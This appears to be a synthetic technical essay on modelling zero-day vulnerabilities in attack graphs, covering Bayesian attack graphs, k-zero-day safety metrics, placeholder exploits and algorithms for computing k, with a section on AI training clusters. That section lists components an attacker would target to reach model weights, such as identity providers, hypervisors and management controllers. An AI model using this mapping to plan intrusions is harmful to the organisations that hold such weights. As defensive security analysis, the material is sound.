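# Representing zero-day and unknown vulnerabilities in probabilistic attack graphs

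## Attack graphs and unknown vulnerabilities

An attack graph maps the ways an intruder could work through a computer network, one break-in at a time. Security analysts draw it from a list of machines, a record of which machines can connect to which, and a scan for known software flaws. They then look for routes from outside the network to whatever they want to protect. The scan looks for published flaws, so a flaw that only the attacker knows about is missing from the graph, and a route that depends on it looks closed when it may be open. Since about 2010, researchers have tried to include unknown flaws in the graph, either by counting how many an attacker would need or by giving each one a probability.

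### How an attack graph works

The usual attack graph has two types of node. A *condition* is a fact about the network or the attacker's position in it, for example that a machine runs a mail service, that another machine can connect to the database, or that the attacker has an ordinary user account on a machine. An *exploit* is a break-in that uses a flaw. Arrows run from conditions to the exploits that require them, and from each exploit to the conditions it produces. *Efficient Attack Graph Analysis through Approximate Inference* (Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues, 2016) defines this as a directed bipartite graph, where "bipartite" means that every arrow joins a condition and an exploit.

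An exploit needs all of its conditions to hold together, which is an AND relation. To attack the database, for example, the intruder needs a running database service, a machine that can connect to it, and some privilege on that machine. A condition needs only one of the exploits that can produce it, which is an OR relation. Administrator rights on a server satisfy the same condition whether the intruder got them through the web service or the mail service. A route through the graph is any sequence of exploits in which each exploit's conditions already hold, either from the start or because of an earlier exploit.

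Analysts normally simplify the graph by assuming monotonicity, which means that an attacker never loses a privilege once gained. This isn't always true, but it saves a lot of work. Older attack graphs used one node for each possible state of the whole network, so they grew exponentially. Under monotonicity, routes that differ only in the order of their steps are treated as one, and the graph grows polynomially with the number of flaws.

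### From routes to a probability

A plain attack graph can show that a route exists but not how likely an attacker is to get through it. For that, analysts turn it into a Bayesian attack graph. A Bayesian network is a graph of random variables in which each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on its parents. In the version that Muñoz-González and colleagues use, each node is either true (the attacker has got this far) or false, and the tables follow the AND and OR relations. If we leave out a term they include for errors in the alarm system, the rules are short:

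- If the attacker needs every one of several exploits to succeed, p = p₁ × p₂ × …
- If any one of them will do, p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

Suppose a web server has two published flaws, and an attacker's attempts to exploit them succeed with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5. Both attempts fail with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the attacker compromises the web server with probability 0.8. The attacker can reach the database only from the web server, by exploiting a published flaw in the database, and that attempt succeeds with probability 0.5. The attacker therefore reaches the database with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

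Real graphs have more nodes and more overlap between routes, and the exact calculation becomes impractical for large, dense ones. The input probabilities are a bigger worry than the calculation. They often come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public scale for rating known flaws. In a worked example of a small company network, Muñoz-González and colleagues divided the part of the score that rates ease of exploitation by ten and capped the result at 0.95. The database server had a 79.9% chance of compromise. This rose to 84.8% when they assumed an alarm had revealed a break-in on the mail server, then fell to 24.2% when they also patched the flaw that led from the mail server to the database.

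They acknowledge that such inputs are rough. CVSS ignores the attacker's skill and tools, and their model gives every attacker the same chance of success. They argue that administrators mostly want to know what to fix first, and that a ranking can stay the same despite a good deal of error in the numbers. That seems fair for routine patching, but it is less reassuring when the question is whether a particular, very capable attacker can get in.

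An analyst represents a patch by setting the probability of the exploit to zero. Every unpublished flaw also gets a probability of zero by default. If the database in the two-step case had no published flaw, the answer would be 0.8 × 0 = 0, however skilled the attacker. Muñoz-González and colleagues deliberately leave out unknown flaws. They write that adding an extra attack path for them is easy, but that the literature had no method for choosing its probability beyond asking the administrator for a subjective figure.

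### What counts as a zero-day

A zero-day vulnerability is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so no patch exists. The name means that defenders have had zero days to respond.

People often run this together with a flaw that is public but still unpatched on some machine. Suppose a vendor announces a flaw in its web server in March and ships a fix the same day, and an administrator gets round to installing it in June. From March to June the server is exposed, perhaps badly. But the flaw has a public identifier, a scanner will find it, and an analyst can look up its score and add a node. If somebody had found the flaw in January and kept quiet, it was a zero-day until March, and no scan would have turned it up. (Some writers stretch the term to cover any flaw without a patch, including those the vendor already knows about. The narrower sense is the useful one here, because it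 picks out the flaws that an ordinary attack graph must miss.)

In *Zero Day Attacks*, Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju (2026) reviewed 42 incidents they had gathered themselves, then two public collections of 380 and 892 records. They concluded that the new element in a zero-day attack was the undisclosed flaw, not the attacker's behaviour. If so, zero-day attacks are easier to model, because a modeller can give a hypothetical exploit much the same conditions in the graph as a known one. The evidence is a little circular, though. Both public collections include only cases where someone exploited a software vulnerability before its disclosure, so they could hardly have shown anything else. No collection includes attacks that nobody noticed.

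### Three events that are easy to confuse

"The probability of a zero-day in this product" can mean at least three things, and confusing them will make a model's estimates wrong by a large factor.

Any large program almost certainly contains a flaw that an attacker could use.

**A given attacker holds a working exploit for it.** Someone must find or buy the flaw and turn it into a working tool. The holding probability, h, is the probability that a given attacker holds a usable exploit for a given product at a given time.

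The instance success probability is the chance that an exploit the attacker already holds works on one particular machine. The exploit may fail because the machine runs a different version or has the vulnerable feature switched off, or because the attempt crashes the service.

The three fit together by multiplication:

P(step succeeds) = P(flaw exists) × P(attacker holds an exploit, given that it exists) × P(exploit works here, given that the attacker holds it)

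The product of the first two factors is h, since nobody can hold an exploit for a flaw that doesn't exist. As an illustration, assume a 0.99 probability that the flaw exists, a 0.2 probability that the attacker holds an exploit if it does, and a 0.7 probability that the exploit then works on the machine. The product of all three is about 0.14. An analyst who assigns the node 0.99 because all software has bugs would therefore overstate the probability about sevenfold.

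The distinction between having an exploit and succeeding with it matters less for published flaws, which is probably why the ordinary literature can omit it. A published flaw is known to exist, and anyone may be able to download an exploit for it, so most of the doubt is about whether the exploit works on a particular machine. With a zero-day, most of the doubt is about whether the attacker has an exploit at all. An attacker who has no exploit for a product has none for any machine that runs it, whereas an exploit that fails on one machine may still work on another.

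### A network of three hosts

*k-Zero Day Safety*, a 2014 journal article by Wang, Jajodia and colleagues, gives a small example of what is missed when unknown flaws count as zero. The attacker is outside the network on host 0 and wants *root* (full administrator rights) on host 2.

| Machine | What runs on it | Can host 0 connect to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Host 1 | A web service (http), a remote login service (ssh) and a packet filter (iptables) | Yes to http; to ssh it depends on the policy |
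| Host 2 | ssh | No, the firewall blocks inbound requests |
| Firewall | The firewall's own software | Yes |

Host 1 can connect to host 2, so an attacker who captures host 1 can attack host 2 from it. The administrator has to choose between two settings for the packet filter on host 1. Policy 1, the default, lets anyone connect to ssh on host 1. Policy 2 allows connections only from approved addresses, which don't include host 0's.

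If none of these services has a published flaw, a scanner finds nothing and the attack graph contains no exploits. The analyst concludes that the attacker cannot reach root on host 2 under either policy, and a Bayesian attack graph gives a probability of zero for both. On that evidence, the administrator should pick policy 1, which takes no work to set up and lets outsiders log in from anywhere.

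That choice looks poor if ssh has a flaw that only the attacker knows. Under policy 1, the attacker can use the flaw to break into host 1, then use it again from there to break into host 2. Policy 2 closes that route because the attacker must first get past the packet filter or come in through the web service, which means the attacker needs two different unknown flaws instead of one. An ordinary attack graph cannot represent this difference between the policies.

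### Can anyone measure an unknown flaw?

The obvious remedy is to put unknown flaws into the model, but there is an old objection to doing so. Wang and colleagues trace it to John McHugh's *Quality of Protection*, a two-page workshop paper from 2006, and give the fullest account of it in a 2010 conference paper, the first version of their own work. They argue there that knowing a piece of software doesn't help much, because software flaws are far less predictable than hardware faults. Modelling the attacker doesn't help either, because finding flaws and writing exploits seems to be chaotic. And the existing scores measure how hard it is to exploit a known flaw, when we need to know how hard it is to find a new one. If this is right, a "more secure" configuration may be just as open to zero-day attacks as the one it replaced, and nobody could tell.

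Bellovin (2006) argued in *On the Brittleness of Software and the Infeasibility of Security Metrics* that software cannot have a security rating comparable to a wall's fire rating without a major change in technology. A builder can look up how long a wall with a given thickness of stud, insulation and wallboard will resist fire. But all software has bugs, and some bugs in security software will be security-critical, so even well-audited code can contain a hole that an attacker can exploit very quickly. There is also no measure of the effort a clever attacker would need to find that hole. Bellovin argued that adding layers of defence helps less than people hope, because a layer stops mattering once the attacker is through it. The total strength therefore grows at best in proportion to the number of layers, and each layer is weak to begin with. An attacker can also buy a copy of the system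 and practise attacking it in private.

Ten years later, Flater (2016) made a similar case in *Mostly sunny with a chance of cyber* by comparing computer security with weather forecasting. (Flater works at NIST, the US standards institute, but was giving a personal view.) Radar can miss plenty of small details and still show a hurricane coming, whereas in computer security the small unseen detail causes the emergency. Flater concluded that a probability for something we know nothing about is "nothing but an arbitrarily chosen safety margin".

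Nobody can say which flaw an attacker will find next, but "know nothing" is too strong for most products in a real network. We know what the product is, how large and complex it is, and how many flaws people have found in it before. Flater names size, complexity and transparency as perhaps the best predictors available. In terms of the three events, Bellovin's argument makes existence nearly certain but does not measure the effort of finding a flaw, which goes into the holding probability. Whether anyone can put a defensible range on that depends partly on data, and Wang and colleagues could already cite one study of how many zero-days are available on a single day and another that estimated the effort of developing new exploits.

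There are two main responses to this objection. Wang and colleagues accept it as a worst case and count how many different unknown flaws an attacker would need, without trying to say which flaws are likely. They argue that a higher count means a safer network, because the attacker must have all of those flaws available at the same time in the same network. The other response is to give each hypothetical exploit a probability and combine the probabilities in a Bayesian network. Wang and colleagues call this a natural extension of their own model. It can give more weight to a product with a poor record than to one with a good record, which a simple count cannot do, but it requires probabilities that the objectors say we don't have.

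Bellovin's point about layers is awkward for both. Wang and colleagues note that if flaws turned up independently, the likelihood of an attacker having enough of them would fall exponentially with the number needed, although their metric doesn't depend on this. Bellovin thinks each layer only adds to the attacker's effort. Each view seems right for a different kind of attacker. If an attacker has a fixed collection of exploits and needs two, both must be in the collection, and the probabilities multiply if they are independent. An attacker with the staff and time to find missing exploits can do a second research project after the first, so the total effort is the sum of the two.

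The choice between a count and a probability matters to anyone guarding model weights, the learned parameters of an AI model, because whoever copies them can run the model. Their defenses need to account for state attackers, which are government services, or groups working for them, with the money and staff to buy or develop exploits. A count of two zero-day exploits gives little assurance if such an attacker already has both. A probability can account for this, but it is useful only if someone can justify the number.

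## Adding hypothetical exploits to an attack graph

Unknown flaws have to appear in the attack graph before anyone can count them or give them probabilities. An analyst can look up what an attacker needs to exploit a published flaw and what the attacker gains, but this information doesn't exist for an unknown flaw. Wang and colleagues therefore use only the conditions that most remote break-ins share: the attacker has a machine to attack from, that machine can connect to the target, and some program on the target answers. An analyst can apply this pattern to every service in the network without knowing anything about the flaw. Each use adds a placeholder exploit, a node for a hypothetical exploit of an unknown flaw in a given product.

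### Building the graph

The analyst first lists the machines, the services each one offers over the network, the privileges that exist on it, and the pairs of machines that can connect. Administrators usually have much of this in a network map. Wang and colleagues warn, though, that maps and scans tend to miss disabled services and blocked connections, so somebody also has to read each machine's configuration. The graph then goes together in five steps:

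1. For each service, and each machine that might connect to it, add a placeholder exploit with three preconditions: the service exists on the target, the source machine can connect to the target, and the attacker already has a privilege on the source machine. The result is whatever privilege the service has on the target.
2. On each machine, add privilege-escalation placeholders. These take an attacker from the privilege of a remote service to a higher one, such as root.
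3. Treat firewalls and other network devices as machines that an attacker can break into, with placeholders of their own.
4. Keep blocked connections in the graph as conditions that are false at the start, because a flaw in the firewall may make them true.
5. Add the published exploits, including those that no attacker can reach at present, and join everything up wherever one exploit's result is another's precondition.

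*An Efficient Approach to Assessing the Risk of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Albanese, Jajodia and colleagues, 2013) also defines the finished graph as the known and hypothetical exploits combined, and describes the assumptions as a worst case. The template ignores software quality, so a carefully audited login service and a neglected print server get identical placeholders.

Implementing step 3 from the written definition alone would model firewalls incorrectly. The definition gives a placeholder exploit one result, a privilege on the target, but an attacker who compromises a firewall mostly wants the connections it was blocking. Both papers draw the reopened connection as a second result, without which the modelled attacker would gain nothing from capturing the firewall.

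An example from Wang and colleagues shows why it is useful to keep published exploits in the graph even when attackers can't reach them. Two firewalls protect a server, and only an administrator's workstation may connect to it. The workstation still runs an old remote-shell service, but outsiders can't reach the workstation, so an ordinary attack graph excludes the service as irrelevant. If the service has no published flaw, an attacker needs four different unknown flaws to reach the server (one in the web service at the edge, one in ssh and one in each firewall). If it does have a published flaw, the attacker can get past one firewall, use that flaw to take over the workstation, and attack the server from there. This route needs only three unknown flaws, and an analyst who had pruned the "unreachable" exploit would have missed it.

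### The three-host network again

Wang and colleagues get a graph with eight placeholders under the stricter policy 2, where the packet filter on host 1 stops host 0 from connecting to ssh. The table leaves out preconditions that hold from the start, such as the attacker's control of host 0.

| Placeholder exploit | What the attacker must gain first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| http on host 1, from host 0 | Nothing | An account on host 1 |
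| Packet filter on host 1, from host 0 | Nothing | An account on host 1, and access to its ssh service |
| ssh on host 1, from host 0 | Access to ssh on host 1 | An account on host 1 |
| Firewall, from host 0 | Nothing | Root on the firewall, and a connection from host 0 to host 2 |
| ssh on host 2, from host 1 | An account on host 1 | An account on host 2 |
| ssh on host 2, from host 0 | A connection from host 0 to host 2 | An account on host 2 |
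| Privilege escalation on host 1 | An account on host 1 | Root on host 1 |
| Privilege escalation on host 2 | An account on host 2 | Root on host 2 |

The attacker now has several routes to root on host 2, whereas the ordinary attack graph had none. One is to break into host 1 through http, attack ssh on host 2 from there, and then escalate to root. Another is to break the firewall and attack ssh on host 2 directly. No route needs root on host 1, since an ordinary account there is enough to attack host 2.

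Albanese and colleagues also draw the same network without the packet filter, and that graph has seven placeholders. The filter therefore adds both a barrier and a program that the attacker can exploit. It is worth adding here, but the graph must include both effects to show this.

The list of eight placeholders is already trimmed. Applying step 1 to every pair of machines in Wang and colleagues' connectivity list gives eleven remote placeholders instead of the six in the table. The other five start from host 1 or host 2 and bring the attacker no closer to the goal. A large network has many such extras. Wang and colleagues expect the graph to stay about as complex as an ordinary one, because most machines have only a few open ports. But Albanese and colleagues think that generating the whole graph may be infeasible for a very large network. Their program starts from what the attacker has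 at the outset, adds placeholders from there, and stops following a route once it needs more than a chosen number of zero-days.

### One flaw at a time

An older and simpler approach is to suppose that a single application has an unknown flaw, see how far an attacker could get with it, and repeat this for each of the others. Ingols, Chu and colleagues (2009), in *Modeling modern network attacks and countermeasures using attack graphs*, added zero-day exploits to NetSPA, an attack-graph system from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. According to Wang and colleagues, this work ranks the applications in a network by how serious the consequences of one such flaw would be.

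We can apply the idea to the three hosts, assuming the attacker can escalate privileges once on a machine. Under policy 1, a flaw in ssh gives the attacker hosts 1 and 2, while a flaw in http gives only host 1, so ssh is the bigger worry. Under policy 2, an ssh flaw alone gives an outsider nothing. The method finds the same weakness as the full graph without needing probabilities. It also shows an administrator which product to isolate or replace.

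But a one-flaw ranking misses any route that needs two different flaws, and under policy 2 those are the only routes to host 2. The ranking is therefore useful only as a first pass against an attacker who might hold several exploits at once.

### How much detail to draw

One placeholder per service on each machine is a choice, and researchers have gone both coarser and finer.

*Cyber Deception against Zero-day Attacks* (2023) represents a zero-day coarsely, as one extra arrow, known only to the attacker, between two machines. In a seven-machine example, two such arrows give the attacker additional paths to every target. Muñoz-González and colleagues describe a similar shortcut, an extra attack path into each condition, which they call easy to add but hard to assign a probability. This path could stand for social engineering or an insider as well as a zero-day. It is easy to add partly because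 it is so vague. Since it isn't tied to a specific product, the graph can't show that replacing the product would help, or that the same exploit would work on a neighboring machine.

To avoid that, each placeholder needs a product label. Two machines that run the same ssh software then have two placeholders with the same label, and a later section covers how to model the shared exploit. A label can also cover a component shared by different products. For example, a web server and a remote-access gateway from different vendors may both contain the same encryption library, and a flaw in that library could let an attacker into both. With one label per product, the graph would treat these as two separate obstacles. In a patent granted in 2014, Wang and colleagues describe measuring how similar vulnerabilities are and grouping the similar ones before generating the graph. This requires examining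 the products' internals, which is slow and sometimes impossible with proprietary products.

The most detailed version draws an attack graph inside a single program. *VCAO* (Mishra, 2026) does this for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, to decide where to look for bugs. The nodes are the kernel's entry points, its internal functions, the boundaries between privileges and the attacker's goals. Each entry point or function gets a prior probability of containing each class of flaw. In a test on 847 past vulnerabilities, replacing the graph with a flat list cut the severity-weighted findings per unit of budget by about a quarter. This is some evidence that the graph structure helps bug hunters, though it comes from a single-author preprint. The test doesn't show that the probabilities are right for a particular attacker, and few network owners could build such a graph for every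 product they run.

Adding detail to the graph can also distort its probabilities. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that an attacker holds an exploit for a gateway. A colleague splits the gateway into ten components and, for lack of a better estimate, gives each of them 5% as well. If the components are independent and an exploit for any one of them is enough, the chance rises to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, even though the gateway itself hasn't changed. To keep the total at 5%, the colleague would have to give each component about 0.5%.

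A sensible default is to add one placeholder for each service on each machine, labelled with the service's product and any shared component that an attacker could reach through more than one product. Splitting a placeholder further is worthwhile only if the analyst knows of a difference between the parts, for instance that an attacker can reach one before logging in and the other only afterwards.

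### What the construction leaves out

The template assumes a network connection, a service that listens on it and an attacker who already has a foothold somewhere. An attack that doesn't fit these assumptions needs separate treatment, and often the only option is to represent it as an initial condition, a fact that the graph takes as true from the start.

Wang and colleagues don't individually model programs that only run locally, because there are too many of them and an attacker who gets onto a machine can install more. The privilege-escalation placeholders represent the combined effect of these programs.

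Client software, such as a browser, mail reader or package installer, connects outwards, and the attack comes back over that connection. The firewall in the three-host example lets host 2 make outbound connections, so an administrator who opens a malicious page on host 2 could give the attacker control of that host. None of the eight placeholders covers this. Ingols and colleagues redesigned their system to compute reachability in reverse for client-side attacks, which they called a serious threat based on their analysis of a working network of 84 machines. For a network where engineers download code all day, omitting client software is probably the largest gap in the basic construction.

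Stuxnet, the worm that attacked industrial control systems, carried four zero-day exploits. Wang and colleagues find that their template fits its routes through network shares, remote procedure calls and the print service, but not its route through USB drives. They represent the USB route as a user's mistake, using an initial condition that gives the attacker a privilege on the machine. They add that this helps only if the organisation already has a policy on USB drives.

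A supply chain attack can deliver a malicious update through a trusted channel, and exploiting a hardware flaw, such as one in a processor, may need no network connection. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not cover "time bombs", malicious code planted in advance to go off later. An analyst can add an initial condition for a compromised supplier, or draw the supplier's update server as a machine with its own placeholders, which at least shows how many machines depend on it.

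*Insiders.* An insider is also an initial condition, a privilege that the attacker holds on some machine from the start. Deciding which machines have insiders is difficult. In the k-zero-day model a condition is either true or false, so each machine either has an insider or doesn't. Wang and colleagues suggest deciding case by case, because a well-guarded server is less likely to have an insider than a desktop that many inexperienced people share. A Bayesian attack graph could instead assign each machine a probability of having an insider.

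Attackers also get in without any zero-day, for example with stolen passwords, and a graph that shows only exploits will miss those intrusions too.

### Placeholders for an AI cluster

The published examples use web servers, file servers and firewalls. A cluster that trains or runs a large AI model contains other products an attacker would want to compromise, and several fit the template badly.

| Component | What it does | What an attacker needs first | What its placeholder should give |
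|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-access gateway | Lets staff connect from outside | A connection from the internet | Control of the gateway, and connections to the machines behind it |
| Identity provider | Checks logins for other systems | A connection to its login service | Valid logins on every system that trusts it |
| Orchestration software | Assigns jobs to machines | A connection to its control interface | The ability to run programs on the machines it manages |
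| Hypervisor | Runs several virtual machines on one physical machine | Control of one virtual machine | Control of the physical machine and the other virtual machines |
| Management controller | A small computer inside a server that can restart or reinstall it | A connection to the management network | Control of the server from beneath its operating system |
| Accelerator driver | Lets programs use the AI chips | The ability to run a job on the machine | Control of that machine's operating system |

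The template's result is too narrow for the identity provider and the orchestration software. It would give an attacker a privilege on the machine that runs the identity provider, but the main gain is access to everything that trusts the provider. An analyst should draw logins to those systems as further results, as with the firewall's reopened connections.

An attacker reaches a hypervisor or a driver from a program already running on the machine, so these belong with the privilege-escalation placeholders. Giving each its own node and label is still worthwhile, because a generic "escalation" node doesn't show that hundreds of machines may run the same driver. Mishra includes drivers for graphics chips and fast storage among the kernel code tested, as well as the namespace code that Linux uses to keep containers apart. These drivers and the namespace code are probably the first place to look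 when modelling a cluster where users share machines.

### Two ways the graph goes wrong

Once every service has a placeholder, an attacker can reach nearly everything by some route, so an analyst needs a count or a probability instead of a yes or no. Those numbers can also be uninformative, with every asset looking equally exposed even after the analyst closes a service or adds a firewall. The cause is usually an assumption that is too generous to the attacker. Wang and colleagues give the extreme case of assuming an insider on every machine, which lets the attacker succeed without a single zero-day. They call this the safest and easiest assumption but also the least helpful, since no defence can then improve the result. A firewall placeholder that opens every connection in the network, instead of only those that firewall blocks, can cause a similar problem. The three-host network is a useful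 test, because switching from policy 1 to policy 2 should raise the number of unknown flaws needed from one to two. If it doesn't, there is a mistake in the graph.

The opposite failure, leaving out a component, is harder to notice because the graph looks reasonable. Suppose the graph shows only one route to a server that stores model weights, through the remote-access gateway, the identity provider and then the storage software, so an attacker needs three different unknown flaws. A colleague then points out that the server has a management controller, and that the gateway can connect to the management network. With a placeholder added for the controller, the attacker needs only two flaws. The earlier count was wrong because the graph omitted the controller.

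Adding a placeholder can open routes but can't close any, so a graph with missing components nearly always overstates the number of flaws an attacker needs and understates the probability of a break-in. A missing control, such as an unrecorded packet filter, can have the opposite effect. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a simulation of this problem, in which a defender spot-checks points in an attack graph while an attacker moves through it. The defender did worse when it could check only a random part of the graph, for example 75% of the nodes. The text treats any node that the attacker uses and the defender has left out as a zero-day. The effect on the defender is the same, but the missing node could equally be a forgotten machine with a published flaw, in which case the remedy is a better inventory.

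Real omissions are also unlikely to be random. They tend to be components that scanners miss and no single team owns, such as management controllers, backup systems and suppliers' support connections. It therefore helps to have someone who didn't build the graph list the components independently, and then to add the missing ones one at a time. If the result keeps getting worse with each addition, the inventory is unfinished and the result isn't yet reliable.

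## Counting the zero-days an attacker needs

With placeholder exploits in the graph, an analyst can find the smallest number of different unknown flaws an attacker would need to reach a given asset. Wang and colleagues call this number k, and the approach k-zero-day safety. Published flaws don't count, so k is 0 if an attacker can reach the asset using them alone. If there is no route, k is infinite.

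### Flaws, not steps

An attacker with an exploit for a web server can use it on every machine that runs the same software, so the number of steps on a route is a poor guide to its difficulty. *Network Diversity*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, compares two routes through a small network. One has three steps through three different services. The other has four steps but needs only two exploits, a web exploit used on three machines and one for ssh. The longer route may well be less work, because the attacker can reuse code, tools and skills.

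To count flaws instead of steps, Wang and colleagues need a rule for when two placeholder exploits count as one. They have two such cases:

- Both exploits use the same flaw, for example when an attacker breaks into two machines through the same ssh software.
- One exploit captures a service, and the other is a privilege escalation on the same machine that comes free with it. If nothing isolates the service from the rest of the machine (a sandbox, say, or a virtual machine), an attacker who captures the service gets root as well, without a second flaw.

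They write this as a relation between pairs of exploits, with a symbol that suggests an equivalence relation. It isn't one, because it can link A to B and B to C without linking A to C. In the three-host network, http and ssh on host 1 both run without isolation, so each is related to the privilege escalation on host 1. But http and ssh are different products with different flaws, so they aren't related to each other. This means that we can't simply sort the exploits into groups and count the groups. Wang and colleagues instead look for the largest set of exploits on a route in which no two are related, and the size of that set is the route's count. Then:

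k = the lowest count among all the routes that reach the asset

We take the lowest because the attacker can choose the route. (The published formula compares two sets of exploits, so that it meets the mathematical conditions for a distance. With an empty second set, it reduces to the count above.)

The wording around k often causes off-by-one errors. An asset with value k withstands any k − 1 distinct zero-days, but at least one set of k defeats it. The formal definition calls an asset "safe" for every number below k, so an asset with k = 2 is 0- and 1-zero-day safe. But Wang and colleagues also allow calling it 2-zero-day safe when the meaning is clear from context. Their 2010 paper says a network can resist at most one zero-day attack even though a single ssh flaw can defeat it, and Albanese and colleagues repeat this; the correct number is zero. "2-zero-day safe" could therefore mean that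 two flaws are enough to break in or that the attacker needs a third, so readers need to know which is meant.

For a network with several assets, Wang and colleagues average k across the assets, weighted by how much each is worth. This can hide a serious weakness. Two equally valuable servers with k = 1 and k = 5 average 3, although one zero-day is enough to compromise the first. If a network holds several copies of a secret, it is better to report k for each copy.

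### The three hosts, counted

The attacker starts on host 0 and wants root on host 2. Suppose ssh on host 2 isn't isolated, so capturing it gives root.

| Route | Open under | Distinct flaws |
|---|---|---|
| ssh on host 1, then ssh on host 2 | Policy 1 only | 1 |
| http on host 1, then ssh on host 2 | Both policies | 2 |
| Firewall, then ssh on host 2 | Both policies | 2 |
| Packet filter on host 1, then ssh on host 2 | Policy 2 only | 2 |

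Under policy 1, which lets anyone connect to ssh on host 1, k is 1. Under policy 2, which restricts those connections, k is 2.

A program that implements the definition as written may give a different answer. The table leaves out the privilege escalation on host 2 because it requires nothing more from the attacker, but the full attack graph includes a placeholder for it. The first route then has three exploits: ssh on host 1, ssh on host 2, and escalation on host 2. The relation links the escalation to ssh on host 2 but not to ssh on host 1, which is on another machine. So the largest set of unrelated exploits has two members (ssh on host 1 and the escalation), and the formula gives k = 2 under policy 1 as well. The packet filter would then appear to make no difference, although a single ssh flaw is still enough for the whole attack under policy 1.

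Dropping the free escalations fixes this. In the revised model, exploiting a service that isn't isolated produces root directly, and an escalation placeholder remains only where the attacker would need another flaw. Two exploits are then related only if they use the same flaw, and the count for a route is the number of different flaws on it.

The same small network can have a k of 1, 2 or 3, depending on what we assume about service isolation and insider access. Wang and colleagues note that isolating ssh on host 2 would raise k by 1, to 3 under policy 2. If an insider already has an account on host 1, one ssh flaw is enough, and k falls to 1 under either policy.

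### How to compute k

For a small graph, the analyst can work backwards from the asset. Write down the exploits that produce the asset, joined by OR. Next to each exploit, write the conditions it needs, joined by AND, and replace each of those with the exploits that produce it. Conditions that hold from the start drop out. Once only exploits remain, multiply out the expression into a list of alternatives, each of which is a minimal set of exploits that reaches the asset. For the three hosts under policy 2, the result is:

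root on host 2 = (http AND ssh) OR (packet filter AND ssh) OR (firewall AND ssh)

Each alternative needs two flaws, so k is 2. The attacker could also open up ssh on host 1 through the packet filter and then exploit it, but this longer route includes everything in the second alternative, so it can be discarded too.

Multiplying out is the slow part. If an attacker needs 20 conditions at once and can obtain each in two ways, the list has 2²⁰ (about a million) alternatives.

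Wang and colleagues show that finding k is NP-hard, so no method is likely to be fast on every graph. A fast general method would also solve a large family of problems that have no known fast solution. Their proof starts with an ordinary attack graph of published exploits. Earlier work had shown that finding the attack with the fewest exploits in such a graph is NP-hard. Wang and colleagues insert a zero-day exploit before each published one, so that the attacker can't use the published exploit without it, and they let no two of these zero-days share a flaw. Each attack then has as many zero-days as published exploits, so a fast way to find k would also be a fast way to find the attack with the fewest published exploits.

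When machines share software, keeping only the route to each machine that requires the fewest flaws can also give the wrong count. Two routes into a machine may each require one flaw. If the next machine runs the product exploited on one of those routes, an attacker who took that route can reuse the flaw instead of needing another, but comparing the counts at the first machine wouldn't show this advantage.

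### Checking a threshold

Often an administrator only needs to know whether k is at least some small number, such as 3. For this, Wang and colleagues search forward from the attacker's starting position. At each point, the search adds any published exploits that have become available, since they are free, and then tries each available placeholder in turn. It abandons a branch once the branch has used three distinct flaws. If any branch reaches the asset before that, k is below 3. (The 2014 article describes a positive answer as meaning that k is above the threshold, but the procedure also gives one when k equals it.)

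Their claim that this takes polynomial time for a fixed threshold, meaning that the work grows only as a fixed power of the graph's size, doesn't hold for every network. In their calculation, the exponent is the length of the longest route the search might follow, and the threshold doesn't limit that length. A route that uses one ssh flaw on 500 machines has 500 steps but counts as one flaw. The claim is reasonable for an office network with varied software, but a cluster of identical servers could have very long routes of this kind.

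If every placeholder has a product label, a simpler check avoids the problem. The analyst assumes the attacker has working exploits for two chosen products, then runs an ordinary search to see whether the attacker can reach the asset. If the attacker fails with every pair, k is at least 3. Each search is quick because, under monotonicity, the attacker never loses a capability once gained. A network with 200 products has 19,900 pairs, which are easy to check, and about 1.3 million sets of three, which are still manageable, but the number grows quickly for larger sets. The check also identifies dangerous combinations of products, which an administrator can act on more easily than the value of k alone.

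Wang and colleagues also describe a special case in which finding k itself is fast. They assume that attackers mostly use each machine as a stepping stone, so an exploit needs only one condition from another machine, and that exploits share a flaw only when they are on the same machine or neighbouring ones. Finding k is then much like finding the shortest route on a road map, counting flaws instead of miles, except that the method must also keep track of which flaws the attacker might use again at the next machine. The running time grows roughly with the fourth power of the number of machines, multiplied by the number of placeholder exploits. The second assumption fails when an organisation installs the same login service or driver on every machine, and the method would then have to keep track of those flaws for the whole route.

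### Larger networks

For networks whose complete graph would be too big to build, Albanese and colleagues work in three stages:

1. Check whether k reaches a minimum that the administrator has chosen. If it doesn't, the network needs hardening and there is no reason to go on.
2. Find an upper bound on k with a quick, approximate search that keeps only a few of the best partial routes to each point.
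3. If the upper bound is low enough for an exact calculation to be practical, search for the exact value, ignoring any route that needs more flaws than the bound.

On the three-host network under policy 1, the second stage might start with the firewall, find the route through it and return an upper bound of 2. The true value is 1, but the search would have ended before checking ssh on host 1.

The first two stages were tested on graphs with up to about 90,000 nodes. Checking a threshold of 3 took about 20 seconds on a graph of 80,000 nodes, and the time grew roughly with the square of the graph's size. Computing the upper bound took less than 20 seconds on the largest graphs, but keeping more partial routes slowed it considerably. In most cases, each stage generated less than half of the full graph.

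These graphs cover fewer machines than their sizes suggest, because each node is an exploit or a condition rather than a machine. If 300 machines each run one service and can all connect to one another, the graph has 300 × 299 = 89,700 remote placeholders before we add anything else. A large cluster on a flat network would easily exceed that, so the analyst would have to merge identical machines first.

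There is less evidence on accuracy. Albanese and colleagues compared the upper bound with the true k, which they found by brute force, on graphs of 7, 21, 121 and 341 nodes. When the search kept only one partial route at each point, the bound was about 1.4 times the true value. It improved as the search kept more routes, and it tended to be better on the larger graphs, but it is unknown whether that trend continues up to 90,000 nodes. The error is also dangerous because it makes a network look safer than it is. At a ratio of 1.4, a true k of 5 becomes 7. An upper bound can therefore help show that a network is weak, but showing that it is strong requires the threshold check.

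Albanese and colleagues didn't test the third stage, which they expected to run about as fast as the first. As printed, it also has a mistake. The search moves outward one step at a time and stops as soon as it reaches the asset. Given a two-step route that needs two flaws and a three-step route that uses one flaw three times, it can stop at the shorter route and return 2 when the answer is 1. To be exact, it would have to keep searching until no route needing fewer flaws remained.

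### Diversity that doesn't help

Security experts often advise running different software on different machines, so that one flaw can't compromise all of them. This sometimes raises k. Under policy 1, for example, replacing ssh on host 1 with another login product would raise k from 1 to 2, the same gain as restricting access to ssh on that host.

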